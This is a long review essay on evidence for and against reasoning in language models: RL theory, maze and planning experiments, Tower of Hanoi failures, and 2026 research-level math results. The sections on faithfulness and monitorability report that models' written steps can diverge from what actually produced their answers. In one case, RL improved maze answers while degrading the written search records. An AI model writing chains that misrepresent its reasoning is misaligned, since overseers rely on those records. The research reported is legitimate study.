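The model had learned every step of computing parity from its training data, and reinforcement learning only made it write the steps out more often. Anyone who looked only at its most likely answers would see it go from guessing to perfect accuracy and would probably conclude that reinforcement learning had taught it parity. The in-context-learning account would also explain R1-Zero as a model that came to write out more often the steps it had already learned from its training data. But Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the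 data contain complete, if rare, demonstrations, which they argue is a reasonable way to view text from the internet, even for very hard tasks.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, used no demonstrations. In their task, the model gets a starting point and a jumbled list of arrows that form two separate paths, and must find where the path from the starting point ends. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably answer in one step when the paths are long. The reward depends only on the endpoint, so a model could earn it by wandering back and forth before reaching the end. But they proved that training leads a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the arrows directly, one at a time.

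This result requires enough training examples that start near the end of a path. With them, the model learns in polynomial time and can then follow longer paths than it practised on. Without them, it barely changes even after exponentially long training. This agrees with Qu's finding that reinforcement learning needs the model to occasionally produce a complete solution that can be rewarded. The model also starts with a minimal ability to take the right step, which training amplifies. Because the new long chain consists of repeating this step, the result is compatible with context-directed extrapolation.

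*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a walk between statements. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements within a cluster. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another and have a small probability, proportional to ε. With K clusters of about M statements each, the expected time to reach the goal is roughly KM/ε, so raising ε tenfold makes the model about ten times faster. Search can identify the hard steps and reinforcement learning can make them more likely, but the base model must already contain all of them, so in this theory the large practical gain comes entirely from sharpening.

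### Training on steps that belong to another problem

In all of this theory, the written steps help because they contain correct intermediate results. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of the steps matters. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training solutions included a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored each maze. A program could check every line of such a record, which is impossible for chains of thought in ordinary language.

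They then swapped the records between problems, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the search record of a different maze. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of loop-free mazes. One trained with correct records solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped records 83.3%. The table compares the last two kinds of model before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO:

| Records in training, type of maze | Solved before | Solved after | Valid records among solved mazes, before | Valid records among solved mazes, after |
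|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, loop-free mazes | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Swapped, loop-free mazes | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct, mazes with random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped, mazes with random walls | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, reinforcement learning made the answers much better and the written search much worse. This is possible because the reward depends only on the path. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that intermediate text helps the models for reasons other than what it means to a human reader. They report largely similar results for Qwen3 8B, which had ordinary pretraining.

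It is less clear why the swapped records help. The extra tokens may give the network more room to compute in parallel, regardless of their content. Training on the records may also have taught the model about mazes in general. Deleting the records or replacing them with dots at test time would help distinguish these explanations. As the proportion of training examples with swapped records grew, accuracy fell and then recovered, so consistency across the training set seems to matter.

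The result does not conflict with the theorems. Mazes of a fixed size may not require a long series of dependent steps, and if they don't, a network can solve them without storing results in text. For Li and colleagues' reorderings, the model needed partial results that it could read back. In the parity example, replacing the running results with those of another string would ruin the last step. Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments fall in between, because training on solutions with wrong answers did no harm, but training on empty filler did not work.

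The swapped records do make it harder to infer what a model is doing from how its chain looks, and so does the length of the chains. On mazes of the type used in training, the length of a model's records had a rank correlation of 0.98 with how long A* took to solve the problem, but on an unfamiliar type the correlation was 0.02. The model had learned what lengths were typical of its training data and did not adjust them to the difficulty of new problems. *Position* (2025) objects for similar reasons to treating a chain's length as a measure of effort, and to calling the text a model's thoughts at all.

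### What R1 writes

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label 400 chains of thought from R1, a large reasoning model, on four kinds of task, and checked the labels themselves. R1 usually restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches a provisional answer, then reconsiders that answer one or more times before settling on a final one. How much it reconsiders accounts for most of the difference in chain length between tasks.

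Much of what long chains of thought add is repetition. In one school problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 quickly gets the total of 3 bolts, then rechecks several times what "half that much" refers to. In another problem, eight people sit at a round table and three of them want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and correctly gets 5! × 3! = 720 seatings. It then tries fixing one person's seat, gets 240, alternates between the two approaches, and gets 480 in its twentieth round of reconsidering.

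Some of the long rounds try a new approach, so the extra text is not all wasted. On many AIME problems, R1's accuracy over 50 attempts rose with chain length, peaked and then fell. R1 showed the same pattern when multiplying numbers of 7 to 11 digits. Regardless of chain length, it always succeeded with up to six digits and almost always failed with more than 12.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest two explanations for the decline after the peak, and they saw examples of both. One is that R1 starts with a wrong approach. A model that does this will probably write more before it stops, so the length may be a result of the failure. The other is that R1 finds the right answer and then rejects it. The decline therefore does not prove that more thinking makes R1 worse.

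They also tested whether R1 can use its chain of thought as memory by asking it to choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems, and then repeat the fact. In 30% of the 50 trials, it did not state a fact first. In the rest, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time, and some of the failures ended in gibberish. R1 can store information over a long chain, but much less reliably than the idealized transformers in the theorems, which retrieve earlier output without error.

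R1's behavior can't confidently be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because R1 was also trained on supervised examples of reasoning, about 600,000 of them in the last supervised stage alone. Marjanović and colleagues note that heavy filtering of the training data and some correction by people may have shaped the human-like patterns in R1's chains of thought.

### Right answers after wrong steps

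Lu et al. and Bonial et al. both count right answers after wrong steps as evidence that models do not reason. A model could reach such an answer by remembering it, by guessing, or by making two errors that cancel out, as in Qwen's solution to the problem about 900 residents. It could also work out the answer internally while writing incorrect steps. In that last case, the model would have reasoned, but the chain would be a poor record of its reasoning. A wrong step therefore shows that the written argument does not justify the answer, but it does not show how the model reached it.

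Correct steps don't show that a model relies on them either, since it could produce the answer some other way and write a plausible derivation around it. Testing this requires changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. For example, if the second running result for 1, 0, 1, 1 is changed from 1 to 0, a model that relies on its chain will continue with 1 and 0 and answer 0, which is wrong. A model that computes the parity internally will still answer 1, so the wrong answer would be better evidence of step-by-step computation here.

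Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. To test this, they can change steps in the chain, or add a hint to the prompt and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain mentions it. Valmeekam and colleagues summarize earlier work on faithfulness, by Turpin, Lanham, Chen, Arcuschin and others, as finding that the steps look coherent but are not reliably correct. They criticize this work because there is no formal standard for a correct derivation in ordinary language, and because the judges are either people, who may read too much into the text, or unverified language models.

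Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 passages that contradicted well-known facts, such as one placing the Arctic Circle at Oslo. In that case R1 noticed the conflict, discussed it, and deferred to the passage. Its chain of thought seems to explain its answer well. But over 100 questions with false passages, R1 gave the passage's answer 78% of the time, and so did DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training of this kind. R1's deliberation may have affected individual answers, but overall it did not make the model more or less likely to accept false information.

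### Reasoning without written steps

When a model can solve a problem with less writing, the case for crediting its success to the chain of thought is weaker. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This is compatible with the theorems, because the number of layers still limits the serial work a network can do per token, but a better-trained network can make fuller use of those layers.

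The finding makes comparisons between generations of models harder to interpret. If a new reasoning model outperforms an older one, part of the gain may come from better pretraining, and that part would appear even with short answers. Measuring the chain's contribution requires testing the same model with and without written steps. Comparing R1-Zero's scores before and after reinforcement learning holds pretraining constant, but its chains grew longer as its accuracy rose, so we can't tell from those scores alone how much of the gain came from longer chains and how much from better steps.

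## Tests on altered, unfamiliar and enlarged problems

Changing the problem while keeping the model fixed can also show what the model relies on. A general method should still work after someone renames the objects in a problem or changes a rule in a way that leaves the method intact. A model that has mainly learned how familiar problems usually continue should do worse. Enlarging a problem leaves the names and rules unchanged and instead tests whether the model can apply the rules many more times without a mistake.

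Bonial and colleagues rely on evidence from altered problems, but much of it is older than the first reasoning models, and newer models have done far better on some of the same tests.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed an assumption behind each one. For example, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, counted list positions from 1 instead of 0 in programming, and asked for sums in bases other than 10. In base 9, 14 + 26 makes 41 instead of 40, because the units add up to ten, which is one nine to carry and one left over.

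The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums:

| Base | Answer only | Step-by-step working | Working, after 16 solved sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to ordinary base 10. Its accuracy followed how often people use a base. It could name the next number in base 9 about 90% of the time, so it had not simply overlooked the instruction to use a different base.

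Adding sixteen solved sums to a prompt that only named the base more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy in base 9, from 38.6%. GPT-4 evidently had most of what it needed for these sums but failed to use it without the examples. This is how context-directed extrapolation is supposed to work, but it also means that 38.6% was a poor measure of what the model could do. Models that were better at the ordinary version of a task were usually better at the altered one too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues therefore did not conclude that the models only recite.

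### Blocksworld with its words replaced

In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with unrelated words in place of the usual ones. "Pick up" might become "attack", but the rules for when the action is allowed and what it changes stay the same. Conventional planning programs solve both versions equally well because they don't use the meanings of the names.

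Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, gave models 600 problems in each version, ordinary and disguised, with three to five blocks per problem. GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems and one of the disguised ones. In an earlier experiment that Bonial and colleagues cite, GPT-4 solved 35.6% of the ordinary problems and, without an example, none of the disguised ones.

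OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The disguise was already public, so it could have been in o1-preview's training data. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made a new disguise from random strings of characters, and o1-preview still solved 37.3% of those problems. Its performance depended heavily on familiar words, but it could plan without them, which GPT-4 could hardly do.

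Adding a solved problem to the prompt raised GPT-4's total on the disguised problems from 1 to 26 but lowered o1-preview's score from 52.8% to 41.6%. DeepSeek-R1 also does worse with examples, and both drops are equally hard to interpret.

Larger problems were hard for o1-preview even with the ordinary words. It solved 23.6% of the 110 problems that needed at least 20 moves, mostly those that needed fewer than 28. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified only 27 as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

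### Disguised problems and newer models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the test on much harder problems. The paper's current version includes models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, including some Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The prompt contained two solved examples from other domains, which showed what a plan looks like but not how to solve the task.

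| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many disguised tasks as Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the competition. Older language models had failed almost completely, and this result shows that such failure was not a permanent feature of language models. It does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the newer and older models also differ in size and pretraining.

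Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have done so well mainly because it recognized well-known problems behind the random strings. Its visible chains of thought show that it often identified the problem in four of the eight domains. It recognized Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules alone, and could then have drawn on whatever it had read about Sokoban. In those four domains, its total fell from 104 to 97. Its total fell by the same amount, from 141 to 134, in the other four, where it never identified the problem.

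The model recognized Sokoban on its own even though every name was new. This also looks like what Bonial and colleagues call Apply, which they hold to be beyond language models. They could answer that the model has seen many formal descriptions of Sokoban and that the arrangement of the rules is a familiar pattern. That is plausible, but it takes the account far from its original evidence, in which changing the words was enough to make a model fail.

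Results still vary widely between current models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report scores on Mystery Blocksworld of 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5.4. The disguised names probably don't explain GPT-5.4's low score, since it solved only 21.3% of the problems in another domain that kept its ordinary names. A language model graded the answers, and its totals for GPT-5.4 on Mystery Blocksworld varied by six points when it regraded the same answers.

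### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known test of enlarged problems. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a river-crossing puzzle and Blocksworld.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player first moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then:

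M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023. The method is the same at every size.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The versions without long chains of thought did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium-sized ones. Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero on the largest puzzles. The collapse began at seven or eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi.

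The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but shortened them near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly far from their token limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Even when the prompt included the solution method, accuracy collapsed at about the same size.

That last result fits the in-context-learning account less well than it may seem. According to the account, models fail on unfamiliar problems because the prompt has not led them to the right knowledge. But here the prompt contained the whole method and the models still failed, so their difficulty must have been in carrying it out.

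Shojaee and colleagues also repeated the comparison over many attempts with equal token budgets. The models without thinking caught up on MATH-500, as base models do in many pass@k experiments, but not on medium-sized puzzles. This suggests that tests on old exam problems can miss a real difference between a reasoning model and its counterpart. But the DeepSeek-V3 in this comparison is not a base model, and R1 had learned from worked solutions as well as from rewards, so the difference cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

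### Replies about length and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiments had measured how much a model can write. At about 10 tokens a move, thirteen discs need about 82,000 tokens, over the 64,000-token limit for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, and Apple's revised paper leaves out those with more than 12 discs. But ten discs need only about 10,000 tokens, and eight about 2,600. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain short answers but not wrong moves, and with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

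A better explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of completing m moves is qᵐ. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which would correspond to a success rate of about 99.3% per move. The same rate would give these results at other sizes:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
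| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

With 25 attempts per puzzle, a 3% success rate would often produce no successes. A steady, low rate of mistakes could therefore look like a sudden loss of reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues reject one version of this explanation because R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its sampling. But a model that always takes its most likely token can still make mistakes, so this result does not rule out accumulated errors. They also found that Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would not produce that difference, so larger puzzles probably also make individual moves harder for the model.

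Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to avoid long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns had trouble from four discs onwards, often making legal moves back and forth indefinitely. Long answers are therefore not the only cause of failure, although errors can also add up over many short requests.

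A simpler objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles could not be solved. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, there is no solution for six or more pairs, but the original experiments counted the models as failing these puzzles. Apple's revised paper removes them and points out that the models usually failed at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

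Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. This version is easy despite its length, because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone in 197 crossings. The same model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, which complicates the idea that models collapse at a certain level of complexity.

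Shojaee and colleagues suspect that Claude could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move river crossing because larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, Claude depends on familiar material, as the in-context-learning account predicts. But the river crossing also requires search, while the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so the comparison does not show whether Claude failed because the puzzle was less familiar or because it was harder.

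### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. There were only a few trials, but the models nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. They could state the method correctly for a puzzle whose solution was too long for them to write out move by move.

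Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. They are right that recalling a textbook program is weak evidence of reasoning, but so is a long list of correct moves, since producing one mostly tests whether a model can follow a known rule without error. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi might also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and would sensibly write a program instead.

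Newer models can follow such procedures for longer. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi puzzles by itself, compared with 91% when language models translated the puzzle into a formal description for a conventional planner. Corrêa and colleagues found that several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools, and that GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps. The collapse at 100 to 200 moves was limited to certain models in 2025 and certain puzzles.

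### Small models and the "mirage"

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Zhao and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning a "mirage". They trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models' written reasoning steps were reliable on problems like those in training but broke down when the task, length or format differed.

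The experiment is good evidence that a model can write convincing steps without having learned a method that works more widely, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. A small model trained on a few artificial tasks has little to generalize from, while a large one is trained on text about an enormous range of tasks in many formats. In the word-problem experiments, a skill could transfer to a second setting when just 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting. How far a model can go beyond its training data therefore depends on how varied the data are.

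A similar boundary appears in models with ordinary pretraining, which made little progress in *OMEGA* and DELTA on problems that needed a different kind of solution. But we cannot infer where the boundary lies for a large model from Zhao and colleagues' small ones, and the disguised planning tasks suggest that it has moved quickly.

### Words whose meaning exists only in the prompt

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested in-context learning more directly. They placed common words on an invisible grid and showed the model only a long walk from each word to a neighbouring one. A small version of the grid might look like this:

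| | | |
|---|---|---|
| city | ink | toy |
| air | baby | zoo |
| wing | cat | jam |

After the walk, the model saw pairs such as "ink" and "cat", or "toy" and "jam", and had to complete the pair that begins with "city". The rule is to go two rows down, so the answer is "wing". Knowing what the words mean doesn't help, because only their positions matter, and the model has to infer those from the walk. The actual tests used grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

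Openly released models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did badly at this, even though they had learned the layout from the context. Their internal representations of words that were close together on the grid became similar, and they could continue the walk correctly when they had to do so immediately. But they struggled when the task changed slightly, so that the walk was in the user's message and the next word had to come in the reply.

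GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. Cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking to 128 tokens often lowered its scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes improved with thinking turned off. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly. They had no trouble finding the rule from the examples, so the difficulty was in working out the grid from the walk and then using it.

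This partly supports Bonial and colleagues, who predict that models will fail to use new definitions in a different kind of context. The models failed when they had to infer the meanings but succeeded when the prompt stated them. In the planning tasks with random strings, a much harder example of the second case, the prompt defines every action in full, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could use those definitions to build long plans. The prediction therefore seems to hold for meanings that a model must infer from a pattern, and to be wrong for the best models when the prompt states the meanings.

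The result also makes in-context learning a less convincing explanation of what reasoning models can do. If these models cannot reliably use a 16-word grid they have inferred from context, in-context learning is unlikely to explain their success on long planning tasks without considerable help from skills learned in training. Lepori and colleagues suggest that written chains of thought may give models another way to use information from the context, since a model can write down a pattern and then work from what it wrote.

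### What a lower score can establish

When accuracy falls after a change that leaves the method intact, the model was relying to some extent on familiar material. It may still have been reasoning, since it could use a general method and also benefit from familiar words, which make it easier to keep track of what the symbols stand for. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought for the disguised tasks, as one would expect if the disguise made the same kind of work harder.

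The altered task may also be harder in itself. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than the same sums in base 10. A musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may need two steps instead of one, first recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that there may be no objective way to make two versions equally hard.

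People depend on familiar material too. They judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion is hard to believe, and few adults could add in base 9 as quickly as in base 10. Wu and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that people would do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but could largely recover with enough time. For Blocksworld, Bonial and colleagues cite a 78% success rate for people on the ordinary version but give no figure for people on the disguised one, so o1-preview's fall from 97.8% to 52.8% can't be compared with a human one.

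The size of the drop is more informative than whether there is one. GPT-4 lost practically its whole score when the words of Blocksworld changed, so familiar words could account for nearly all of its success. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 tasks out of 245, so familiar words can account for only a small part of its success. It may still rely on familiar structures, but renaming cannot test for that because it leaves the structure unchanged. Testing for it would require problems whose solutions nobody has written down.

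## Reasoning models on unsolved research problems

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data or be given as an example in the prompt. In 2026, reasoning models solved many such problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including some that experts had worked on for decades.

These results count most directly against Lu and colleagues' original claim that models have only memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn from examples. They also count against the limit proposed by Bonial and colleagues, that a person has to find the idea connecting existing knowledge to a new case. They are much weaker evidence against the broad form of context-directed extrapolation, because a new proof may still consist of steps that resemble published ones.

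When a model is said to have solved an open problem, someone first has to check that the problem was unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the technology site Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found published solutions. Bloom later helped explain a result that was new.

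### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance that occurs often in the grid and rescaling the grid so that this distance becomes one unit. Since 5 = 1² + 2², for example, each point far from the edges has eight others at distance √5. The number doubles with each new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4:

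| Squared distance | Prime factors | Points at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

The distances grow as well, so the grid has to be much larger, and the gain stays small. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1+e), where e shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

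Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain and assess the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Points of the grid correspond to Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and choices between such factors cause the doubling in the table. Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which a single ordinary prime splits into many factors and so provides many choices.

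Let f measure the size of the number system. Apart from a factor of 2, the construction has at most B^f points and at least A^f pairs at unit distance, where A is larger than B and neither depends on f. It follows that:

number of pairs ≥ n^(log A / log B)

If A were 110 and B were 100, the exponent would stay at about 1.02 as the number of points grew, whereas Erdős's conjecture requires it to approach 1.

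Most of the components already existed. Number theorists knew how to build suitable sequences of number systems, called infinite class field towers, and had used them in coding theory and in research on packing spheres. Alon and colleagues identify the unlimited growth of the number system as a new ingredient. Sawin explains that people would have missed it because generalizing Erdős's grid to any other fixed number system gives the same bound as before, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had also considered letting the size grow, but that seemed too hard to control.

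People had little part in finding the proof. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (May 2026), it came from a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a program for searching through proof strategies. The model wrote the proof in one go, and people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) names one researcher who ran the model and two who checked the result. The outside mathematicians later simplified the argument. Sawin noticed, for example, that one prime was enough where the model had used several.

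The mathematicians disagree about how original the proof is. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought and concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". The model spent most of its effort trying to disprove a conjecture that experts believed, tried many ideas quickly, and worked methodically once it reached the decisive one. Bloom considers the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalization of Erdős's. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise, given a reason to look, would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

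### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near a point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map is reversible near every point, because two points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible everywhere. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions:

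F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand; at the second point, for example, F₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case was still open when the counterexample appeared.

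The map is easy to check, but the mathematician Terence Tao argues in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. The map's three polynomials have degree up to 7, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero. Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

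The model gave working formulas but no explanation of why such a map should exist. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained to Fortune (2026) that current AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Mathematicians soon supplied an explanation. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits one mathematician with finding an infinite family of counterexamples a day later and another with a geometric explanation within four days.

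In Tao's version of the explanation, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, so it can arise from three pairs: L₁ and L₂L₃, L₂ and L₁L₃, or L₃ and L₁L₂. Multiplication therefore sends all three pairs to the same cubic. It is still reversible near any pair whose linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, because a small change in one pair does not produce either of the others. The space of pairs has too many dimensions, so one also needs a three-dimensional slice that polynomial formulas can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. Such a slice exists, but Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why.

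The explanation thus starts from elementary algebra that was certainly in the training data, but nobody had combined these ingredients into a counterexample in 87 years. Mathew and Alpöge chose the problem, and Anthropic reports that the prompt included non-mathematical encouragement.

### Proofs of upper and lower bounds

Timothy Gowers, who helped assess the unit distance result, first misunderstood it as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He reasoned that a program might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Results from the following autumn weaken this reassurance because they include long impossibility proofs.

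One problem concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The obvious method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the record upper bound in August 2026 was 2.371339, and even broad generalizations of the standard method could not bring the bound below about 2.3078.

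OpenAI's models proved that ω is exactly 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the two halves of the result. The faster method, from October, uses Volker Strassen's theory of tensors (tables of numbers in more than two dimensions) and the way polynomial multiplication behaves in that theory, so it extends known work, but in a different direction from the work that had produced the records. Several mathematicians have since re-proved or generalized this half, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out the algorithm.

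The November paper proves that no method can do better. The best earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and these say nothing about the exponent. The new argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method beats 9/4.
2. One could then use it to compress, again and again, a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different.
3. A separate theorem sets a minimum cost for such networks.
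4. Enough compression would bring the cost below that minimum, so the method cannot exist.

Most of the paper's 111 pages are devoted to constructing the compression, and OpenAI also checked the exponent's value by computer. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the lower bound more shocking than the answer. He had never expected proving that ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in complexity theory.

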